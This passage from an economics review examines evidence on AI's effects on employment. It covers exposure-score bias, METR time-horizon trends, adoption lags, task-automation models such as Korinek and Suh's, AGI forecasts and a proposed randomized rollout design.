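$$\Delta \log L_o = -q \times h_o$$

where Lₒ is employment in occupation o, hₒ is the share of its work time that people spend using AI, and q is the response of employment to each unit of AI time. If q is 0.35, an occupation that uses AI for 10% of its hours loses about 3.5% of its jobs. Since each AI hour saves about 0.35 hours, this is full conversion.

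Finally, they re-estimate the Budget Lab's and Chandar's comparisons from the survey and calculate the largest q that fits each margin of error. In their version of Chandar's comparison, employment grew by about 0.6% more in the most exposed quarter of occupations than in the least exposed quarter, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.9% to +6.3%. Under the assumptions above, the share of work time spent using AI was about 11 percentage points higher in the most exposed quarter. Dividing 4.9 by 11 gives a largest q of about 0.44, and the full calculation, which treats each occupation separately, gives 0.45.

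| Comparison | Relative change in employment (95% interval) | Largest q that fits | q under full conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget Lab, re-estimated to early 2026 | +1.3% (−5.0 to +7.6) | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Budget Lab, with the 2015–2019 trend removed | +1.6% (−4.9 to +8.2) | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Chandar, re-estimated to early 2025 | +0.6% (−4.9 to +6.3) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

None of these results excludes full conversion, which would have reduced employment in the exposed occupations by roughly 4.6% in the main Budget Lab comparison and 3.9% in Chandar's. Both figures lie inside the intervals. The central estimates are slightly positive, so the results aren't evidence that full conversion happened. They do exclude much larger losses, such as a 10% relative fall in exposed occupations.

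Meng and Chen find a similar result in a separate set of government statistics on 686 occupations. Between May 2022 and May 2025, employment did not grow significantly more slowly in more exposed occupations within the same broad group. Comparing occupations across broad groups, they find a significant decline of about 2.7% for each standard deviation of exposure. But the same comparison shows a 1.6% decline for 2016–2019, before chatbots, though it is not quite significant.

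### What the calibration assumes

The calculation requires employment to respond to AI time in the same way in every occupation. It also requires parallel trends, no spillovers between exposed occupations and the rest, and workers in the time-use survey who resemble those in the employment data.

The most doubtful assumption is that AI hours are proportional to exposure. Across 22 broad occupation groups, Meng and Chen find that AI hours rise with exposure only 23% as steeply as proportionality implies, with an interval from −9% to 56%. They warn that this pattern may not hold for individual occupations. If it did hold, full conversion would reduce employment in the Budget Lab's exposed occupations by only about 1% relative to the others, and the survey would have almost no chance of detecting it.

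Meng and Chen also made important choices after seeing the results, including which occupations had enough respondents and how to match occupation codes over time. They disclose these choices, along with a correction that shows the Budget Lab result is borderline. They estimated the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the data. With 499 resamples, the version without the 2015–2019 trend excluded full conversion, but with nearly 2 million it did not.

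The effect could also be larger than if employers turned all the labor AI saves into job cuts. Employers might cut more jobs than AI can currently replace because they expect it to improve. Workers' reports of their own AI use also leave out systems that run without them, such as a chatbot that answers customers directly.

Interviewing more people would remove only some of the uncertainty, because the rest comes from occupations growing and shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI. But null results become more informative as AI use grows. If AI hours doubled and everything else stayed the same, full conversion would reduce employment in the Budget Lab's exposed occupations by about 9%, and a null result with a 5% or 6% margin would rule that out.

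### Exposure scores built from chatbot logs

A study can also miss an effect because it sorts occupations badly by their exposure to AI. The observed exposure measure relies on Claude conversations, and Claude's users are not typical workers. Yin and Ogut (2026) calculate in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business ones, but only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations.

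To find out how much the choice of exposure score matters, Yin and Ogut ran the same regression with ten scores based on Claude and Microsoft Copilot, using 13.1 million records from Census Bureau survey data covering 2015 to 2024. The largest estimated fall in employment was 1.9 times the smallest. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest Claude data and 0.22 points using the latest.

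Yin and Ogut then replaced each occupation's share of conversations with its share of employment:

| Source of the score | Original estimate (points) | After reweighting | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | −0.139 | −0.010 | 93% |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.191 | −0.110 | 42% |

Copilot's users resemble the workforce more closely, so a smaller correction makes sense. But the reweighted figures are not necessarily closer to the truth. Reweighting raises the scores of large occupations and puts cashiers among the most exposed, even though the number of cashiers doesn't affect how much of their work AI can do. Yin and Ogut's version of the Anthropic score uses shares of conversations, whereas Massenkoff and McCrory count a task as covered once its use passes a threshold. That should make Massenkoff and McCrory's score less sensitive to heavy use by programmers. The original employment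 estimates aren't reliable measures of AI's effect either, since six of the ten scores fail the check for parallel earlier trends.

### When measurement error hides or exaggerates an effect

Random errors in a score usually make an effect look smaller, just as misclassifying firms does. Errors that depend on who uses a platform can do more. Yin and Ogut show that, in a large sample,

$$\frac{\text{estimated effect}}{\text{true effect}} = \frac{\lambda \kappa}{\lambda^2 \kappa + 1}$$

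where λ is how much the score rises when true exposure rises by one unit, and κ is the variation in true exposure divided by the variation in the score's noise. If λ is 1 and κ is 4, the estimate is 80% of the true effect. If the score overstates differences between occupations, with λ at 2, the estimate is only 47%. If the score understates them and has little noise, with λ at 0.5 and κ at 16, the estimate is 160% of the true effect.

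Much of this is a difference in scale, though, which Yin and Ogut remove by standardizing their scores. The remaining error can shrink an effect or reverse its sign, but it can exaggerate one only if the score also reflects something else that changed employment. That could easily have happened after 2022. With a score that gives extra weight to programmers, part of the technology industry's post-pandemic layoffs would look like an effect of AI. If technology firms had been booming instead, the same score would have hidden job losses caused by AI.

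The greater risk to the null results is that the comparison group includes an occupation exposed to AI. For example, an occupation whose clerks use ChatGPT heavily but rarely use Claude might score zero on observed exposure. Any jobs those clerks lost to AI would then narrow the gap that Massenkoff and McCrory measure.

Chandar is more optimistic about scores that rate what AI could do instead of counting conversations. They correlate strongly with later use of Copilot, and Chandar argues that worthless scores would not predict changes in employment. The correlation with Copilot is reassuring, but the Budget Lab's researchers found little correlation between such scores and use of Claude. A score can also predict employment for reasons unrelated to AI, for example because exposed jobs are easier to do remotely.

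Meng and Chen recommend that employment trackers report how many hours workers in each occupation spend using AI. Worker surveys can measure this without relying on one company's customers, but Yin and Ogut note that these surveys are often too small to give reliable figures for narrowly defined occupations.

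## Using past estimates to forecast transformative AI

All estimates so far describe AI that can do part of people's work. Transformative AI would be able to do most of it, and its economic effects would be at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody has observed an economy with such AI, so a forecaster who relies on past estimates has to assume that the effects of weaker systems carry over to much stronger ones.

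### A treatment that keeps improving

AI changes between the start of a study and its publication, unlike a policy such as a $15 minimum wage. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours and was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

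Most of the studies that compare people with and without AI have data from before March 2025:

| Study | AI in use | End of data | Time before November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, call center | Assistant based on an early GPT model | 2021 | Over 5 years |
| Bonabi and colleagues, Italian ban | ChatGPT | May 2023 | 3.5 years |
| Demirci and colleagues, freelance posts | ChatGPT | July 2023 | 3.3 years |
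| Humlum and Vestergaard, Danish registers | Workplace chatbots | December 2024 | 1.9 years |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger, American firms | Generative AI of all kinds | Early 2025 | 1.7 years |
| He and colleagues, software company | Cursor and Claude Code | April 2026 | 7 months |

The time horizon is a rough measure of how much the treatment has changed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is more certain than the individual estimates. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doublings also differ in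 difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Software tasks with checkable answers are also where AI has improved fastest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizon with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. So a 27-fold increase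 in the time horizon doesn't mean AI can do 27 times as much of an office worker's job.

### Adoption lags

Old estimates are more useful than the table suggests if employment responds to the AI that firms have built into their work rather than to the best model on the market. Adoption grows much more slowly than capability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that people used AI to help with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. Most forecasters had expected 4%.

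Researchers can measure these lags. ChatGPT's business version came out nine months after the original, and in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, junior employment began to fall about two quarters after a firm first advertised for an AI integrator. If such lags were stable, a forecaster could use them to predict when models already released will affect jobs. For example, if firms take three years to reorganize around a new model, the job losses and gains of 2026 come mostly from the models of 2023, and those of 2029 will come mostly from models that already exist.

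The lags may not be stable, though. If the lag shrinks from three years in 2026 to one year in 2028, employment in 2026 reflects the models of 2023, and employment in 2028 reflects those of 2027. The labor market would go through four years of AI progress in two. This could happen if AI agents take over some of the work of installing AI, such as connecting it to a company's records and rewriting the company's procedures. A shorter lag is less likely where the delay comes from regulators, unions or customers who want to deal with a person. Forecasters need to know both how long adoption took and what delayed it, but existing studies mostly show only how long it took.

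### Ten tasks

Even with no lag, the effect of automating a little work may be a bad guide to the effect of automating nearly all of it. Suppose a product needs ten tasks, each of which takes a person one hour, and AI takes over one task at a time and does it for free. When it takes over the first, people need 9 hours per unit instead of 10, so output per hour rises by 11% (10 ÷ 9 = 1.11). When it takes over the ninth, the remaining human time drops from 2 hours to 1, so output per hour doubles. When it takes over the tenth, making the product takes no human labor.

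As in the call-center example, labor is the only cost, buyers get the whole saving, and the effect on employment depends on the elasticity of demand. Employment starts at 100.

| Tasks AI has taken over | Human hours per unit | Rise in output per hour from the latest task | Employment, elasticity 0.5 | Employment, elasticity 1 | Employment, elasticity 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |
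| 1 | 9 | 11% | 95 | 100 | 105 |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 71 | 100 | 141 |
| 9 | 1 | 100% | 32 | 100 | 316 |
| 10 | 0 | No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an elasticity of 1.5, an economist could study nine automations, correctly find that each one created jobs, and still be completely wrong about the tenth. With an elasticity of 1, the same nine studies would correctly find no effect on employment. Only the first employment column shows early job losses that would give any warning.

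The example is unfair to gradualists in some ways. In real jobs, employers invent new tasks, and AI usually leaves part of each task, such as checking the result, to a person. Humans may also keep doing some of the last tasks because people prefer it, as with priests and judges. And if AI takes over the making of only this product, its workers can make something else. Automating the tenth task is a disaster for workers in general only if AI also reaches the last tasks in most other products at about the same time.

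### What the economic models need

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, predicts AI's effect on output from two numbers:

$$\text{gain in GDP} \approx \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving on those tasks}$$

If AI affects 5% of the economy's tasks, weighted by their value, and makes them 15% cheaper, output rises by about 0.75%, the product of the two percentages. This rule comes from Hulten's theorem, which describes how small improvements in parts of an economy add up. The rule is useful because researchers can measure the share of tasks affected from surveys of AI use and the cost savings from workplace rollouts.

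The rule works well only for small changes. In the ten-task example, the first task accounts for a tenth of costs and AI eliminates all of it, so the rule predicts a 10% gain, close to the actual 11%. If AI eliminates the costs of nine tasks at once, the rule predicts a 90% gain, but output per hour actually rises tenfold, or 900%. The later tasks matter more because each has become a larger share of the remaining costs. Acemoglu was estimating the effects of AI on a limited set of tasks, so this is not a criticism of his work, but the same calculation should not be extended to AI that can do most work.

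Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the whole path to full automation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can.) Tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do all those below a threshold that rises over time. People can do any task. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one is hard to make up for with more of the others. How hard depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Korinek and Suh set at 0.5 in their simulations. With that value, output is

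$$Y = \frac{A}{\Phi^2/K + (1-\Phi)^2/L}$$

where Φ is the share of tasks machines can do, K is the stock of capital (including computers), L is the amount of labor and A is the general level of technology. Their simulations start with machines able to do 61% of tasks. Holding capital at its starting level, the model implies these values for output and wages, with the starting point set at 100:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wages |
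| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 77 | 96 |
| 61% | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 119 | 83 |
| 80% | 131 | 44 |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 |

Someone with data only from the first two rows would conclude that automation greatly raises output and slightly raises wages. After that, wages fall steeply, reaching their lowest point when people are still needed for 18% of tasks. They fall because so many workers are competing for the few tasks left to people that some have to take work a machine could do, and an employer won't pay them more than the machine would cost.

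In reality, capital would not stay fixed. Automation makes investment more profitable, and more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If there is a long tail of ever more complex tasks, wages can rise forever as long as automation isn't too fast. In one scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages keep growing too. With the model's parameters, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until machines are taking over 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Beyond that, wage growth slows, and above 18% wages collapse. These percentages come from an illustrative calibration and are not forecasts. But they mean that even if a study correctly finds that automation has raised wages, faster automation could lower them.

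Other scenarios set a date by which machines can do everything. If that date is 20 years away, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it arrives. If it is five years away, they collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks still to be automated, and wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine. Korinek and Suh also find that a scarce input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, eventually lowers wages even when automation is slow.

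| Model | What it needs | Where the number could come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | Share of tasks affected | Surveys and usage records |
| Acemoglu | Cost saving per task | Workplace rollouts |
| Korinek and Suh | How easily one task's output replaces another's | Partly from rollouts that follow several stages of production |
| Korinek and Suh | Pace of automation | Repeated measures of use, task by task |
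| Korinek and Suh | Response of investment | National accounts |
| Korinek and Suh | Complexity of the remaining tasks | Tests of AI models, if anything |

Natural experiments have produced something close to the third of these numbers. Demirer and colleagues' value of 0.25 for σ measures how well extra code replaces human effort in finishing software, though only between stages of one kind of work. The complexity of the remaining tasks is the hard one to estimate, and it largely determines what happens to wages in the long run. Studies of jobs cover tasks that AI has already taken over or helped with, so they can't show whether AI will need two more years or fifty to do the rest.

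### When everyone uses AI

Natural experiments become harder to find as AI spreads. Comparison groups are already shrinking, since many workers use AI even when their employers don't promote it.

Suppose each additional percentage point of AI use removes 0.3% of jobs, and the economy has two halves of equal size, one more exposed than the other:

| | AI use, more exposed half | AI use, less exposed half | Jobs lost, more exposed half | Jobs lost, less exposed half | Gap (points) | Average loss |
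| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 50% | 20% | 15% | 6% | 9 | 10.5% |
| Late | 95% | 90% | 28.5% | 27% | 1.5 | 27.75% |

The total loss grows from about a tenth of jobs to more than a quarter, while the gap a comparison would measure shrinks from 9 points to 1.5. With a margin of error of 5 points, similar to those of the main American surveys, researchers would find a clear effect early and a null result later.

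Researchers would still notice that more than a quarter of jobs had gone. But they would struggle to show how much of the loss was due to AI, because they could only compare the economy before and after.

As in the regional studies, comparing more and less exposed workers misses economy-wide changes even before everyone uses AI. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, an extreme case, workers move freely between tasks, so they all earn the same wage. If that wage collapsed, the comparison would show no difference in pay. Real workers can't switch so easily, but when office workers who lose their jobs go into care work or construction, they still push down pay in the comparison group. A nationwide investment boom would also raise demand for labor in both groups, and exposure scores leave out entirely new kinds of work.

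Some variation in access will remain, because firms will get the newest models at different times and some countries may keep restricting them. Economists could then estimate the effect of an upgrade by comparing users of a new model with users of an older one. But adding up these estimates wouldn't give the effect of AI as a whole, because each comparison leaves out whatever the upgrade did to everyone. Researchers need a model of the economy to estimate those shared effects, as they did for robots.

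### Gradual change or a threshold

Many people take the small effects so far as a sign that change will be gradual. Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that AI is best understood as a normal technology unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but says no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The labor evidence fits this view fairly well. Three years of fast progress produced no general loss of jobs, and the studies of programmers found that human review and customers' attention limited what faster coding could achieve.

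Others think the same evidence is little help in predicting what happens once AI crosses some threshold. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says he has argued for a year and a half that current models' poor ability to learn on the job limits their productivity, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. If one missing ability keeps AI from replacing most workers, AI's effects on jobs should be small until developers supply that ability.

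Both views therefore predict roughly the small effects that economists have found. If someone gives each view a 50% chance, and thinks small effects by 2026 were 95% likely under gradual change and 90% likely under a threshold, the evidence should raise their confidence in gradual change only to about 51% (0.95 ÷ 1.85). But the threshold view is hard to refute because it predicts small effects until the last moment, so its supporters should specify what they expect to see before the large effects arrive.

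For forecasting, the reasons early effects are small matter more than their size. At the software company that ordered twice the output, human review looked like a fixed limit until automated reviewers took over much of it. If better AI keeps removing such obstacles, the early estimates are a poor guide to later effects. Obstacles such as legal liability or customers' trust may last much longer. Occupations in which AI can already do nearly every task, perhaps including some kinds of translation, offer a partial test. Losses there should accelerate as AI takes over the last tasks if the threshold view is right, but continue at the same pace if simple extrapolation is right.

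There is some evidence on bottlenecks in AI research itself, which matters because self-improving AI is the most commonly proposed route to a sudden change. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that AI seems to have roughly doubled the speed of progress at one leading company without a shortage of computing power for experiments preventing it. Davidson takes this as evidence against the strongest bottleneck theories, but thinks such a shortage could still slow progress later.

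### Recent forecasts

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Median superforecaster, same panel | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Ege Erdil | AI better than any human expert before 2029, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% |
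| Daniel Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50% |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Together with the median date, this implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

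The panel's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it may cost up to five times as much as human labor. In the earlier example, it could leave one task in ten to people, and at five times the cost, few employers would use it for the other nine. AGI might therefore not replace everyone in an office, and its arrival would not settle what happens to jobs.

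Patel (2026) hosted a November 2026 discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, with Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly over whether AI could greatly speed up AI research with a fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely within three years. Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research in the next few years, and expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear quickly after that. Neither position is based on AI's effects on employment so far.

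Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress in capabilities than occurred. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, was 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point. This suggests that AI progress alone is not enough to predict future employment, and that a calm labor market does not prove that AI is not progressing.

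### Measurements that would help

Natural experiments can measure some of the quantities that forecasters now have to assume, although they can't date the arrival of transformative AI. One is how much more people buy when AI lowers a price. Customers probably don't care whether a chatbot or a more powerful agent made their lawyer cheaper, so this estimate should apply to later AI better than a productivity estimate does. Extrapolating from a 10% price cut to a 90% one is still risky.

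Another indicator is the time from a model's release to its regular use at work, and from then to changes in staffing. Researchers could measure both intervals for each generation of AI. If the total fell from two years to six months, that would be an early warning even if employment had barely changed.

Hiring is the most sensitive early signal because it can fall steeply while employment barely changes. But hiring reacts just as strongly to interest rates, so a sudden drop does not by itself show what caused it.

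To identify the cause, researchers could plan rollouts in advance instead of relying on natural experiments. An AI company about to release a new agent could choose at random which business customers get it first. It should randomize by employer, not by worker, because a firm that gives the agent to half its staff still makes one hiring plan for all of them. Before the rollout, the researchers would publish which outcomes they will measure, such as hiring, hours, pay and headcount, and the smallest effect they could detect.

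Such an experiment would need thousands of firms. If employment growth varies between firms by about 20 percentage points (one standard deviation), it would need about 1,600 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% effect on employment. If early access changes behavior at only half the firms that get it, the average effect halves and each group needs 6,400 firms. Almost no employer could run this experiment alone, but a large AI company might have enough customers.

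The rollout could also measure some spillovers. The company would offer early access to 80% of its business customers in half of the chosen cities, and to 20% in the other half. Comparing firms without access in the two sets of cities would show whether these firms gained or lost jobs because of their neighbors' AI use. The comparison would still miss effects on the whole country, such as a change in interest rates, because they would affect both sets of cities alike.

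Besides the list of who got access, AI companies would need to share data such as hours of use by employer and occupation, whether people handed over tasks or worked on them with AI, and the dates of upgrades, price changes and outages. A statistical agency could link these records to payrolls without giving AI companies or employers each other's raw data. AI companies have a commercial interest in the results, so outside researchers should control the analysis and have the right to publish it whatever they find.

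Timing is the hardest part. Employment takes at least several months to respond, but few customers will wait a year for a tool their competitors have. They might accept a six-month delay, but at the current pace the time horizon would more than triple in that time, so the last firms to get access would start with a much better agent than the first ones did. The company would have to keep some early customers on the original version for all six months, or the experiment would measure several different treatments at once.
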